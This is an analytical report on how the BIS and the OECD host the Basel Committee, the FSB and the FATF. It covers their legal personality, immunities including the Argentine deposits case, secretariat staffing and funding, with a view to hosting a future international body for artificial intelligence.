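# Hosting of the Basel Committee, FSB and FATF by the BIS and OECD, and possible hosts for an AI body

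## The three standard-setters and their two hosts

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are international bodies that agree on rules for finance. The Basel Committee deals with the safety of banks, the FATF with money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and the FSB with threats to the financial system as a whole. No treaty created any of them. They depend day to day on two older organisations that host them. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel hosts the Basel Committee and the FSB, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris hosts the FATF.

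Virtually all countries with active international banks adopted the Basel Committee's 1988 rules on bank capital, according to the Committee's own history, and FATF ministers counted more than 200 jurisdictions under their standards in April 2024. Yet the bodies that set these rules own almost nothing. In its financial report for the year to 31 March 2026, the FSB (2026) declares no assets, liabilities or revenue, and it omits a balance sheet as "not meaningful under the current setting". Timothy Geithner, when he was US Treasury Secretary, called the FSB a "fourth pillar" of global economic governance, alongside the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, which have their own treaties, buildings and payrolls. A paper from Brookings (2011), the Washington research institute, cited Geithner's phrase and added that there was "extremely limited knowledge"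 of how the FSB operates.

All three bodies are standard-setters, which means they agree rules that their members promise to apply through national law. Each has its own members and makes its own decisions, but a host institution provides some or all of what it needs to operate. An international standard-setter for artificial intelligence could also start within an existing organisation, without waiting for a treaty.

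### What the three bodies do

The Basel Committee is the oldest of the three. The BIS traces it to the 1974 collapses of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States, which exposed weak supervision of banks' international business. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of large industrial economies, set up the committee at the end of that year. In a three-sentence press notice the following February, the BIS (1975) confirmed the committee's creation and said its job was to help the governors with "surveillance and exchange of information". The notice did not mention setting standards.

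The 1988 Basel Capital Accord required banks to hold capital, chiefly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Basel II followed in 2004 and Basel III, the response to the financial crisis, from 2010. Today the committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors. Four are from the United States, according to the membership list in the Basel Committee's *Organisation and governance*. The committee reports to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, which is made up of the heads of its member institutions. Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, this group appoints the committee's chair and approves changes to the charter.

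The leaders of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 to tackle the laundering of drug money. Two years earlier, the United Nations had estimated the world's drug trafficking proceeds at 300 billion dollars. *Financial Action Task Force – 30 Years* (2019), the body's own history, lists 16 first members: the seven summit countries, the European Commission and eight other states. Within a year they had agreed 40 Recommendations on how to detect, prevent and punish money laundering. Countries that follow these make laundering a crime and require banks to find out who is really behind a transaction and to report suspicious ones. The FATF also took on the financing of terrorism in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012.

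By 2019 the FATF had 38 members, and nine regional bodies modelled on it extended the network to 205 jurisdictions. Teams of assessors examine each country's laws and how well those laws work in practice, and the FATF publicly names countries with serious gaps. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) makes the FATF answerable to the ministers of its member governments, who meet every two years. At their latest meeting, in Washington in April 2026, the ministers gave particular weight to fraud, according to the announcement of the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026).

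The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest advanced and emerging economies, established the FSB in April 2009, during the financial crisis, to succeed the Financial Stability Forum. The G7 had created that forum in 1999 to coordinate national and international financial authorities and watch for vulnerabilities (Helleiner, 2013, in *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013*). The FSB still does mostly this. It looks for weak points in the financial system, coordinates the specialised standard-setters, including the Basel Committee, and checks whether members have kept their commitments. Its charter, which the FSB (2012) attached to a report for the G20's Los Cabos summit, also allows it to write standards itself where no specialised body is responsible or where an issue cuts across several sectors.

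The FSB's 70 members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 25 jurisdictions, and ten international organisations and standard-setting bodies. Both hosts, the BIS and the OECD, are members, so each has a seat in the plenary, the meeting of all members that makes the FSB's decisions. The plenary decides by consensus, as do the FATF's plenary and the Basel Committee. The FSB reports to the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors, and heads of state and government.

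### The BIS and the OECD

The BIS is a bank that opened in May 1930 to handle the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. Switzerland granted its charter under a treaty with Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan, and promised not to change the charter without those governments' agreement. The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* resembles a company's founding documents, with an authorised capital of 500 million Swiss francs in 200,000 shares and J. P. Morgan among the founders. Reparations soon lost their importance, but the bank continued to operate. The central banks of 63 jurisdictions now own it and use it as a meeting place, a research institute and a bank for their own reserves. The banking business is profitable, and for 2025/26 the BIS (2026) reported a net profit of 1,018 million special drawing rights, the IMF's unit of account.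 A host with such earnings can support another body without first asking governments for money.

The OECD is a more familiar type of intergovernmental organisation, founded by a convention signed in 1960. Its member governments, most of them in wealthy countries, use it to compare and coordinate policy on matters from taxation to education. They fund it partly through assessed contributions, which are compulsory fees set by an agreed scale. Most of the rest comes from voluntary contributions, often given for one project and for a limited time. These are harder to budget for, because a government can let them lapse without breaking any rule. FATF members pay assessed contributions to the FATF's own budget, on a scale modelled on the OECD's.

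Although the two hosts differ, treaties gave both of them legal personality and a set of privileges and immunities. Legal personality is the capacity to sign contracts, own property, employ people, and sue and be sued in one's own name. Privileges and immunities are the legal protections of an international organisation and its staff, such as freedom from lawsuits, searches and national income tax. The BIS's *Overview* lists a separate protocol on immunities from 1936 and a headquarters agreement with Switzerland from 1987.

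A body that wants a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare and support its members' work, needs someone to sign the lease and the employment contracts. A committee with no legal existence can sign neither, but it can ask its members to lend people. Most of the Basel Committee's secretariat consists of officials on secondment, which means they are lent for a fixed period. The FSB became an association under Swiss law in January 2013, which it said gave it legal personality and greater financial autonomy (FSB 2013), but it kept its office at the BIS.

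### Why the founders did without a treaty

The FSB's 2012 report states the reasons for avoiding a treaty most plainly. G20 leaders had asked for a more enduring organisation. After a working group reviewed the options, the members concluded that a treaty-based intergovernmental organisation was not an appropriate legal form "at this juncture". They wanted the FSB to stay flexible and member-driven, with senior officials who took part in person and trusted one another. The wording allowed for a treaty later, and the members planned to review part of the question after about five years. In 2026 the FSB was still a Swiss association at the BIS.

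For the Basel Committee and the FATF, the reasons for not using a treaty have to be inferred more from what the founders did. They moved fast, whereas a treaty has to be negotiated, signed and then ratified, or formally approved by each country, often by a vote in parliament. The Group of Ten governors could set up the Basel Committee without these steps. Herstatt failed in 1974, and the new committee met in February 1975. That same year it issued the Concordat, a set of principles on which country's supervisor watches over a bank's foreign branches. The FATF had its 40 Recommendations in 1990, before it had a proper office. *20 years*, an earlier anniversary text, dates its secretariat at the OECD to 1991–1992. Few governments would have ratified a treaty for a body they expected to close, and the G7 had conceived the FATF as a temporary forum, with a mandate that carried an end date until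 2019.

Informality also speeds up routine business. Before the FATF ministers' meeting of April 2026, the European Commission needed the consent of EU member states to sign the declaration. The states gave it by written procedure in two days, according to a notice from the Council of the European Union (2026), which classed the text as a "non-binding instrument". This was an easy case because a declaration commits nobody to much. Informality saves less time when large sums are at stake. The Basel Committee spent almost six years on intensive preparation for Basel II, even though it needed no treaty. Informality mainly speeds up founding a body and changing its mandate, and does much less to help regulators agree on a difficult rule.

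The other attraction was control. The Basel Committee's members are agencies, not states, and each sends a senior official with the authority to commit the agency. Central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers sit in the FSB's plenary. These officials choose their own chair and agenda, and largely choose their fellow members. The Basel Committee considers how much a country's banks matter to international stability before it recommends a new member, and the FSB allocates seats partly by economic size, so the United States has three and Hong Kong has one. A treaty conference would have brought in foreign ministries and, later, parliaments. It would also have had to find a place for members that are not states, such as Hong Kong and the European Central Bank. The Basel Committee had no treaty to amend, so it could enlarge itself in 2009 and 2014.

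Non-member countries have reason to see this differently. Most of the 205 jurisdictions in the FATF's network apply standards that 38 members adopted, although the regional bodies take part in the discussions. The FSB runs six regional groups that bring in about 70 further jurisdictions, and the Basel Committee has a consultative group. Through these groups, non-members can give their views but cannot take part in the members' decisions. A treaty open to all states would probably have given them more say, but it would also have created a larger and slower forum, which the founders did not want.

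The founders also gave up legal force. Basel Committee decisions have none, and both the FSB's charter and the FATF's mandate expressly create no legal rights or obligations. The three bodies rely instead on their members' promises, backed by peer reviews. The record is mixed. The 1988 Accord spread far beyond the countries that wrote it, but Basel III has fared less well. The committee finished the package in 2017, and *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms* reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, has since warned G20 finance ministers that its adoption remains incomplete. A treaty might not have prevented this, since governments delay on treaty obligations too. Occasionally a standard acquires legal force from elsewhere. In 2019, United Nations Security Council Resolution 2462 bound UN members to the FATF's principle that countries must criminalise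 all terrorist financing.

The chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance of Banking* points out that the Basel Committee is not an international organisation and has no legal personality. Countries inside and outside its membership still apply its standards. The FATF's anniversary history calls it an "international organisation", but under its mandate of the same year the OECD still provides its secretariat. A body without a treaty needs a host because it has to get legal cover (legal personality and immunities), staff, offices and money from somewhere. The table gives the main supplier of each. "Shared" means that the host supplies one part and the hosted body or its members supply another.

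| Hosted body | Legal cover | Staff | Offices | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | BIS | Shared | BIS | BIS |
| FSB | Shared | BIS | BIS | BIS |
| FATF | OECD | OECD | OECD | Members |

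## Legal status, contracts and immunity from lawsuits

The BIS and the OECD have legal personality and immunities by treaty, but the bodies they host have much less. The Basel Committee has no legal personality, and lawyers can dispute whether the FATF has any. The FSB is a legal person, as an ordinary association under Swiss private law. These differences determine who signs contracts for a secretariat, whom an injured firm can sue and what it could collect if it won.

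### Three degrees of legal existence

The Basel Committee (2018) does not claim legal personality in its charter. Its secretary general manages the secretariat's money, equipment and staff, but the BIS provides the secretariat, and only the BIS can enter into contracts on its behalf.

The FATF's ministers were more ambiguous in the 2019 mandate, calling the FATF an "intergovernmental body" but describing its members as working together "in the form of a task force". The OECD is the "channel" for the secretariat and other services, so the FATF does not need to sign contracts for them itself.

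Whether a body like the FATF is legally an international organisation depends on the definition used. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts rules of international law, proposed one in 2011. It requires a treaty or another founding instrument governed by international law, and a separate international legal personality. A resolution of a conference of states can be enough as the founding instrument, so a body without a treaty could still qualify. Paragraph 48 of the FATF's mandate is a bigger obstacle, because it disclaims legal rights and obligations, and such a text can hardly create a legal person. Those who give more weight to practice could still argue that the FATF qualifies, because it has a plenary, a budget, a president who owes their duty entirely to the FATF, and a secretariat that takes its instructions from that president and not from the OECD.

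Lawyers have long disagreed about where an international organisation's legal personality comes from. Some derive it from customary international law, which develops from what states do, and others only from a founding treaty. Anne Peters notes the dispute in *Die funktionale Immunität internationaler Organisationen und die Rechtsweggarantie* (2011) without taking a side. The FATF has no founding treaty, so it has an arguable case for legal personality only on the customary view.

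Like the FATF's, the legal status of the BIS, a company owned by central banks, was once in doubt. According to Peters, an arbitral tribunal accepted the BIS as an international organisation in 2002 and traced its origin to a treaty between states. The FATF did not originate in a treaty, and the arguments against treating it as an international organisation are stronger than those in favour. This makes little practical difference as long as the OECD signs contracts on its behalf.

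### The FSB as a Swiss association

The FSB also lacked legal personality until 2013, so it could not sign a long-term agreement with the BIS in its own name. Its members had ruled out a treaty, so they made it an association under Swiss law. Under Article 60 of the Swiss Civil Code, a group with a non-commercial purpose becomes a legal person once its written articles show that it intends to be one. It needs no starting capital or parliamentary ratification. The members adopted the articles on 28 January 2013, and the FSB signed its funding agreement with the BIS the same day.

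The FSB (2025) amended its articles of association at a plenary in Madrid on 11 June 2025. Four of the ten articles limit what the association can demand from its members or cost them:

- Under Article 3, members take part in line with their own legal and policy frameworks, which the association cannot override. Any member can leave at any time.
- Article 7 provides for money from the BIS, under a renewable multi-year agreement, and for voluntary contributions from members. It provides for no membership fee, so a creditor of the FSB could not pursue members for unpaid dues.
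- Under Article 9, the association's liability stops at its own assets, and members and their representatives are not responsible for its debts. Membership does not waive a state's sovereign immunity, which is its protection from foreign courts, or the privileges of members such as the IMF.
- Article 10 leaves policy work to the FSB's separate charter. Decisions in that work are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations under the articles. Members can recuse themselves from decisions that conflict with their own legal frameworks.

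Without the clause on sovereign immunity, a finance ministry that joined a private association in Basel might seem to have accepted the authority of Swiss courts. A treaty would not have raised this risk. The annex of members lists the Basel Committee, which has no legal personality, so it is unclear how the Committee could enforce its rights as a member in a Swiss court.

Legal personality allows the FSB to act in its own name. It founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a Swiss foundation that promotes a worldwide code for identifying the parties to financial transactions, and it can still appoint or remove the foundation's directors. But legal personality also means that the FSB can be sued. In the notes to its 2025/26 accounts, the FSB acknowledges that it faces this risk as a Swiss association, and it does not invoke any immunity of its own. A treaty-based organisation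 would normally have immunity, whereas the FSB's main protection is that it owns nothing.

### What the BIS's treaties cover

Switzerland granted the BIS a charter under the Hague Convention of January 1930. Paragraph 10 makes the bank's property and the deposits it holds immune from expropriation, seizure and confiscation, in peace and in war. Under paragraph 5, the bank's statutes prevail over any conflicting Swiss law, present or future. Sixteen governments thought the 1930 wording expressed their intention imperfectly, so in 1936 they signed a protocol in Brussels that extended the protection to assets other institutions hold on the bank's behalf. According to the BIS, many more governments have joined since.

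The texts of 1930 and 1936 protect property. Immunity from lawsuits comes from Article 55 of the BIS's *Statuts* and Article 4 of its 1987 headquarters agreement with Switzerland. Under Article 4, a claimant can sue the BIS only if it has formally waived its immunity, if the claimant is a business partner in a dispute over a banking or financial transaction, or if a BIS vehicle has caused damage. Disputes with staff go to the bank's administrative tribunal. Either side can end the headquarters agreement with two years' notice, but the immunities of 1930 and 1936 do not depend on it.

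None of the agreement's 31 articles names a hosted body, although the Basel Committee had existed for 12 years by then. The agreement therefore protects a hosted body's people and documents only through some connection with the BIS, which is stronger in some cases than in others.

Documents have the clearest protection. Under Article 3, all documents and data media that belong to the BIS or are in its possession are inviolable, wherever they are. This protects a draft on a BIS server even if the FSB wrote it. A copy held by a finance ministry is not protected and falls under that country's rules on access to documents.

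The protection of staff depends on their contracts. Under Article 14, BIS officials are immune from lawsuits over what they do, say and write in their official functions, even after they leave. This covers most FSB secretariat staff, who have BIS contracts, but a few people on secondment keep their contracts with their home institutions. According to the FSB, organisations other than the BIS supplied one of the secretariat's 37.6 full-time posts at the end of March 2026. Article 18 gives foreign experts on temporary missions for the BIS the same protection as officials, but it is uncertain whether a mission for the FSB counts as one for the BIS. The same question arises for anyone who works for the Basel Committee on a contract with their home institution.

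The host also decides whether to waive an official's immunity. The general manager of the BIS must waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the bank's interests. The agreement gives the chairs of the FSB and the Basel Committee no part in this decision, even when the official works for them.

Visiting delegates have the least certain legal protection. Article 12 protects members of the BIS board and representatives of its member central banks from arrest, unless they are caught in the act, and from lawsuits over official acts. Their papers are also inviolable. The article does not mention bank supervisors, securities regulators or finance ministries, which make up more than half of the national authorities in the FSB. Article 20 requires Switzerland to help anyone whom the BIS receives in an official capacity to enter and stay in the country, but it does not give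 them immunity. A ministry official may be protected as a representative of a foreign state, but that protection does not come from the host.

Two later agreements have broader wording, though neither applies in Basel. When the BIS opened an office in Hong Kong in 1998, China promised freedom of meeting to the bank's members and to "other institutions in their relations with the Bank". The Swiss promise covers only the bank and its member institutions. The agreement with Canada for an innovation centre in Toronto (BIS 2024) defines the bank's "official activities" to include everything appropriate to its purposes under Article 3 of its statutes, one of which is cooperation among central banks. The Basel Committee fits this description easily, but the FSB fits it less well because its members include finance ministries and market regulators.

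### The OECD's protection of the FATF

A supplementary protocol to the OECD's 1960 convention sets out the organisation's legal capacity and immunities. For European members, it carries over the 1948 rules that governments wrote for the OECD's predecessor. These rules protect the organisation, its officials and the representatives of its member countries. A separate agreement with France covers the headquarters in Paris.

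The OECD provides the FATF's secretariat, so its staff have a good claim to protection as OECD officials. FATF papers at the OECD's headquarters should also have the same protection as the OECD's archives. Delegates are in a weaker position. Officials from China, India and Singapore, which belong to the FATF but not the OECD, come to Paris for an FATF meeting and not as representatives of OECD members. The FATF's mandate requires a jurisdiction that hosts a plenary to be able to facilitate attendance, but it has no provision on immunity for delegates once they arrive. Delegates with diplomatic status are protected separately, but an official from a financial intelligence unit may have no protection.

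### The case of Argentina's deposits

Creditors of Argentina tested the BIS's immunity in 2009. Argentina's financial system had collapsed in 2001–02, and investors held unpaid judgments against the country from a federal court in New York. From autumn 2005, Argentina's central bank moved more than $2 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to the BIS. Part of the aim was to place the reserves in "more protective jurisdictions", according to *Cases of the Day*, an account of related US litigation on the law blog Letters Blogatory.

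Two investment funds in the Cayman Islands, NML Capital and EM Limited, tried to seize Argentina's assets at the BIS in Basel. On 5 November 2009 a local judge ordered the attachment, or provisional seizure, of the assets for claims of 291 million and 741 million Swiss francs. The debt enforcement office told the BIS the same day to freeze them. The BIS invoked its headquarters agreement, the Swiss foreign ministry supported it, and a cantonal authority declared both orders void in April 2010. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, in *136 III 379* (2010), dismissed the funds' appeal on 12 July.

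The court first relied on Article 4, under which no one can attach deposits at the BIS without the bank's express prior consent. The bank had never given it. The funds argued that the immunity served the bank's functions and did not cover a debtor using the bank to hide assets. The court replied that international organisations have immunity for everything they do, whereas states have it only for their sovereign acts. It reasoned that an organisation exists only for its purpose, so all its acts must relate to that purpose. In any case, taking deposits from central banks was the core of the BIS's work.

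The funds also accused Argentina of abusing the immunity. The court refused to examine this, reasoning that national judges would put an organisation's independence in question if they could decide which of its activities were necessary and which were abusive. The organisation's own view therefore had to prevail. Only Switzerland and the BIS could take the matter further, through talks or arbitration between them. The judges conceded that the funds had no direct access to any independent body and could only ask the Swiss authorities to challenge the BIS's position. The court nevertheless considered this a proportionate limit on the right of access to a court guaranteed by the European Convention on Human Rights.

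The funds then turned to the Swiss government, which rejected their request in October 2012. The government said it had nothing to do with managing foreign central banks' deposits at the BIS, as MercoPress reported in *Hedge funds targeting Argentina miss the target* (2012). *Enforcement against State Assets and Execution of ICSID Awards in Switzerland*, an article in a Swiss arbitration journal, describes two later decisions in which the court again confirmed absolute immunity for state assets in the care of an international organisation.

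Peters thinks the court reached the right result for doubtful reasons. In her view, an organisation should have only the immunity it needs for its tasks, and judges should check whether the act in dispute directly serves those tasks. She calls it perverse to give an organisation immunity when it exceeds its powers. She still favours generous immunity for the BIS, because governments should not be able to put pressure on it and because the volume of its transactions exposes it to many lawsuits.

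The choice between these two approaches could decide whether a hosted body is immune from lawsuits. The 2010 case concerned deposits, which have the strongest protection in the agreement, and it did not involve the Basel Committee or the FSB. But if the organisation's own view prevails, the BIS can declare that hosting is one of its functions, whereas under Peters's test a judge would have to examine that claim. The Basel Committee would probably pass the test, since central banks created it to cooperate on supervision, but the outcome for the FSB is harder to predict.

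### Three firms in search of a defendant

Suppose that a regional bank has to raise expensive new capital because its regulator has adopted a Basel III rule. The bank cannot sue the Basel Committee, because the Committee is not a legal person. It could sue the BIS, which provides the Committee's secretariat, in a civil court in Basel, but the BIS would plead immunity. None of the three exceptions to that immunity would help the bank, though one would allow a claim by a pedestrian injured by a BIS car. Even without immunity the case would be weak, because the regulator made the rule and the BIS did not. Realistically, the bank would have to sue the regulator in the courts of the regulator's own country. If it won, the court could strike down the rule or, in some countries, award damages from public funds, but the bank would still have no access to the BIS's assets.

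The FSB can be taken to court. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system, and national regulators require these banks to hold extra capital. A bank that believed it had been listed negligently could sue the FSB in Basel, where the association is domiciled. Article 10 of the association's articles might not stop the case, because the articles govern relations among members and the bank is not a member. The bank would still have to prove that the FSB had acted unlawfully and had caused the loss, even though a national regulator had imposed the capital requirement.

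The FSB controls no assets, so it considers it "unlikely" that it would pay anything if a legal claim against it succeeded. The BIS owns the FSB's offices and equipment and the funds that pay its staff, and the members owe nothing under Article 9. The funding agreement commits the BIS only to "reasonable efforts to support the FSB in the event of a legal challenge", which might cover lawyers but is not a promise to pay damages. The FSB reported no significant contingent liabilities (debts that would arise only if some future event occurred) at the end of March 2026.

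An exporter in a country that the FATF has publicly named for serious gaps would have the most difficulty suing successfully. After the announcement, a foreign bank might close the exporter's account because it no longer wants customers from that country. To sue the FATF, the exporter would first have to persuade a court that the FATF is a legal person. If it sued the OECD in Paris instead, the OECD would invoke its immunity from lawsuits and seizure. The exporter would also have difficulty reaching the FATF's budget, because the OECD handles the spending. Sovereign immunity would probably defeat a lawsuit against the FATF's member governments in a foreign court. The exporter could still sue the bank, but the bank may have had a contractual right to close the account.

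### The question of a remedy

Critics object that immunity can leave people harmed by a body's actions without a legal remedy. The European Court of Human Rights set the usual test in 1999, in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany*, a case about workers at the European Space Agency. It accepted the agency's immunity but gave great weight to whether the claimants had a reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court cited this ruling in the Argentine case and upheld immunity even though the funds had no such alternative. Peters argues that the Swiss judges misread the ruling, because the European court had said only that the proportionality test must not force an organisation to apply national labour law. She writes that the test would serve almost no purpose if it could never lead to the lifting of immunity.

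Defenders of immunity reply that an international body needs protection from its host country. As Peters herself points out, a state that mistreats foreign diplomats risks the same treatment for its own, whereas an organisation cannot retaliate. If judges in Basel could award damages over a capital standard, 27 other jurisdictions would have reason to doubt that the Basel Committee treated everyone equally. This is a good argument against letting the host country's courts decide alone, but it does not explain why no one else should decide.

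Article 23 of the headquarters agreement requires the BIS to make suitable arrangements to settle contract disputes and other private-law disputes in which it has immunity. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) now requires the government to secure a similar commitment in every new headquarters agreement. A supplier with an unpaid invoice for work on an FSB conference can rely on Article 23 if its contract is with the BIS. An outsider's claim for damages might also fall under "other private-law disputes". But in the Argentine case the court let the BIS choose the arrangements, and it did not treat Article 23 as a way for a claimant to have the immunity reviewed.

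The most persuasive reply is that the standards bind no one until a national authority adopts them, so anyone harmed by them can seek a remedy from that authority. This argument works well for bank capital. The Basel Committee must consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days. An affected bank can object then, object again when its own regulator proposes the rule, and then go to court.

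The reply is weaker when the harm does not come through a public authority. Banks can cut off customers in a country as soon as the FATF names it, before any government has issued an order that a judge could review. Even then, an organization with immunity may still allow a remedy. The World Bank accepts lawsuits in countries where it has an office or has issued securities, and claimants who win a final judgment can seize its assets, as Peters notes. The OECD could waive its immunity or agree to arbitration over a listing, but the exporter cannot force it to do either.

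## Staff and offices

The host employs and pays the staff of these secretariats, though they work for the hosted body. The secretariats are small. The FSB's shrank from 39 full-time posts to 37.6 in the year to March 2026. The FATF's is larger and seems to be growing. It had 68 staff in mid-2024, according to the FATF's annual report for 2023/24. *GAFI Reporte anual 2024-2025* (Gómez Muñoz, 2026), a summary for Mexico's institute of public accountants, gives the figure in the next annual report as 86. The two counts may not cover the same people, since the FATF's staff budget rose by only about 9% between 2024 and 2025.

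### An American examiner at the FSB

A bank examiner who leaves the US Federal Reserve for a few years at the FSB signs a contract with the BIS, on the BIS's terms and salary scale, because the FSB has no employees of its own. The FSB's secretary general, John Schindler, appoints the secretariat's staff, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. The examiner answers to Schindler, who acts on the instructions of the FSB's chair. The plenary appoints both the secretary general and the chair. The BIS has a seat in the plenary but no other place in this chain of command.

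If the examiner disputes a dismissal or a pension calculation, the case is against the BIS and goes to the bank's administrative tribunal. The examiner has no contract with the FSB, and therefore no contractual claim against it. When the job ends, the BIS pays to move expatriate staff home if they meet its conditions. The examiner will probably return to the Federal Reserve or another authority, since most of the secretariat comes from the FSB's members.

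Most of the FSB secretariat's staff come from national authorities for a limited time, but the BIS employs and pays them while they are in Basel. On its governance page, the FSB describes these staff as on secondment from member authorities, but in its accounts it uses "secondment" only for the few people who keep their home contracts. The IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority were the only organisations besides the BIS to contribute to the secretariat in 2025/26.

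According to the accounts, 72% of the secretariat's staff are from Europe, 14% from the Americas and 14% from Asia. That leaves nobody from Africa, although South Africa is a member and ten of the 25 member jurisdictions are emerging or developing economies.

### A supervisor on loan to the Basel Committee

Staff at the Basel Committee are normally on secondment in the ordinary sense. A supervisor from the Central Bank of Brazil, for example, might come to Basel for a fixed period to support a working group on bank capital. According to the Basel Committee, the secretariat circulates papers, keeps records, runs the website and stays in touch with non-member authorities. The secretary general may lead a meeting if the chair cannot attend.

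Under the Committee's charter, the chair selects the secretary general on the recommendation of a panel that includes the BIS. This gives the BIS, as host, a say in who runs the secretariat, whereas at the FSB it has only its seat in the plenary. The Brazilian supervisor works for the secretary general, who reports to the chair. The current chair is Erik Thedéen, the governor of Sweden's central bank.

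The supervisor would take a grievance to the BIS tribunal if on a BIS contract, but would have to use the procedures in Brasília if still employed there. Either way, the supervisor could not bring a case against the Committee itself.

Most people on loan return home, sometimes to a better job. Carolyn Rogers came to Basel from Canada's banking supervisor, served as the Committee's secretary general from 2019 to 2021, and left to become senior deputy governor of the Bank of Canada. Both institutions are members of the Committee.

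### An analyst at the FATF

The FATF recruits more like an ordinary international organisation. Applications closed in January 2026 for policy analyst posts in Paris and at the FATF's training institute in Busan, South Korea. The OECD's vacancy notice, *Policy Analysts*, requires at least three years' experience. Candidates who reach the selection stage record a video interview, take a written test and have a panel interview. The contract runs for 24 months and can be renewed to a maximum of 36. Pay in Paris starts at €6,852 a month, free of French income tax.

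The work of an analyst on these terms includes helping assessors judge whether a country's laws against money laundering are effective and preparing follow-up reports on countries with serious gaps. Some of these countries are members of the FATF, the OECD or both.

The analyst's superior is the executive secretary, whom the FATF's president proposes and the plenary appoints for a renewable three-year term. Violaine Clerc took up the post on 1 June 2022. According to an OECD vacancy notice for the post, the executive secretary is responsible to the plenary for carrying out the FATF's work plan but accountable to the OECD for managing staff and money. The executive secretary must also make sure that the secretariat follows the OECD's staff regulations, work closely with the office of the OECD's secretary-general and manage certain risks in the OECD's risk register.

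An analyst in conflict with a manager can also ask the OECD's mediators for help, and the OECD's administrative tribunal hears formal employment disputes. The FATF president directs the analyst's work but is not the employer, and so would not be the defendant.

Eight of the FATF's 68 staff in mid-2024 were on secondment or loan from their governments. The FATF values such staff for their knowledge of their own jurisdictions and expects their governments to benefit from what they learn in Paris. Other staff have to find their next job themselves, and some move to the private sector. David Lewis, executive secretary until 2021, later led advice on money laundering rules at Kroll, a consultancy.

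A few staff stay for decades. Vincent Schmoll joined the secretariat in 1998, rose to deputy executive secretary and had worked with 24 presidents by the time he died in February 2024. Presidents serve for two years, and until 2019 most served for one, so long-serving staff are often the only people who remember why members made a particular decision. Under a maximum contract of 36 months, few staff will stay as long as Schmoll did. Ministers agreed in April 2024 to make the budget more stable, partly to give professional staff more job security.

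The host's rules also affect who can apply. According to the FATF's annual report, candidates from any member country can compete for every post in the secretariat. The analyst posts fit this principle, because they were open to nationals of both OECD and FATF members. But the OECD's *Young Associate 2026-28* notice limited a junior position at the FATF to nationals of OECD countries. That excluded people from eleven FATF members, including China, India and Singapore, the home country of T. Raja Kumar, who was the FATF's president from 2022 to 2024.

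### Divided loyalties

Staff in this position have reasons to please two institutions besides the one they serve. The host controls their pay, pension and any disciplinary action. The national authority they came from may decide their next promotion.

The conflict with the host is clearest in the FATF's case. The OECD's code of conduct (2017) requires officials to be loyal to the OECD, to further its interests and to work under the authority of its secretary-general. They may not take instructions from any government or from anyone else outside the organisation. The FATF's secretariat consists of OECD officials, yet under the FATF's mandate they act on the instructions of the FATF's president, a senior official from a member government who has no position in the OECD. Read literally, the code would forbid them to follow the president's instructions.

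The two texts can be reconciled, because the president gives instructions as an officer of the FATF, not of a government, and the OECD agreed to provide a secretariat for a body with its own leadership. A FATF anniversary booklet describes the secretariat as independent of the OECD. The arrangement works as long as the two institutions agree. If they disagreed in public, FATF staff would be in difficulty, because the code bars officials from undermining a position that the OECD's secretariat has adopted. The code has no guidance for cases where the FATF has adopted a different position.

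The main safeguard against the host's influence is that the host does not choose the head of the secretariat alone. The plenaries of the FSB and the FATF appoint their own heads, and the Basel Committee's chair makes the final selection for its secretariat. The two plenaries also approve their bodies' work programmes and budgets. Under the FSB's charter, its secretary general owes a duty only to the FSB, which matters because candidates often come from institutions with a stake in its work. Schindler came from the Federal Reserve, and his predecessor, Dietrich Domanski, came from the BIS. These rules protect junior staff less well, because their contracts and pensions remain with the host.

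Loyalty to the home authority is harder to deal with. An examiner who expects to return to the Federal Reserve has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody there sends instructions. The OECD's code covers this in principle, because an official's past, current or prospective relationships with a government should not influence their work. Officials negotiating with a future employer must also avoid tasks that create a conflict of interest.

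That last rule suits someone about to join a consultancy, but it is much less practical for staff on loan, who know their next employer from the first day. Almost everything the Basel Committee does affects the Central Bank of Brazil, so under a strict reading the Brazilian supervisor could work on almost nothing. A narrower rule that kept staff off reviews of their own country would be easier to follow. Deciding by consensus gives some further protection, because all the other countries would have to agree to a draft that favoured one.

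A contract with the host also makes the examiner less dependent on the home authority. While the examiner is in Basel, the Federal Reserve does not pay the salary and cannot cut it. But the examiner then depends more on the BIS. A secondee who stays on the home payroll is less dependent on the host but still depends on the home authority for a salary.

The secretariats would lose practical knowledge if they hired only people with no national authority to return to. A supervisor who has inspected banks knows which rules a bank can evade and which ones inspectors cannot check. Members may also trust a draft more when people from their own agencies have worked on it. For the Basel Committee, which relies on national supervisors to apply its standards, these advantages probably outweigh the risk of employing people who will return to their agencies.

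### The cost of American taxes

A hosted body takes on the host's contracts and staff rules, and some of the rules are expensive. Switzerland does not tax BIS salaries, including those of staff who work for the FSB. But the United States taxes its citizens and green card holders wherever they live, so an American would take home less than a German colleague in the same job. To treat staff equally, the BIS refunds the US tax and charges it to the FSB's budget.

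In 2025/26 these refunds came to CHF 1.6 million, about a tenth of the FSB's total spending of CHF 15.2 million and roughly the average cost of four staff members. The year before, they came to CHF 453,000. The FSB gives no reason for the increase.

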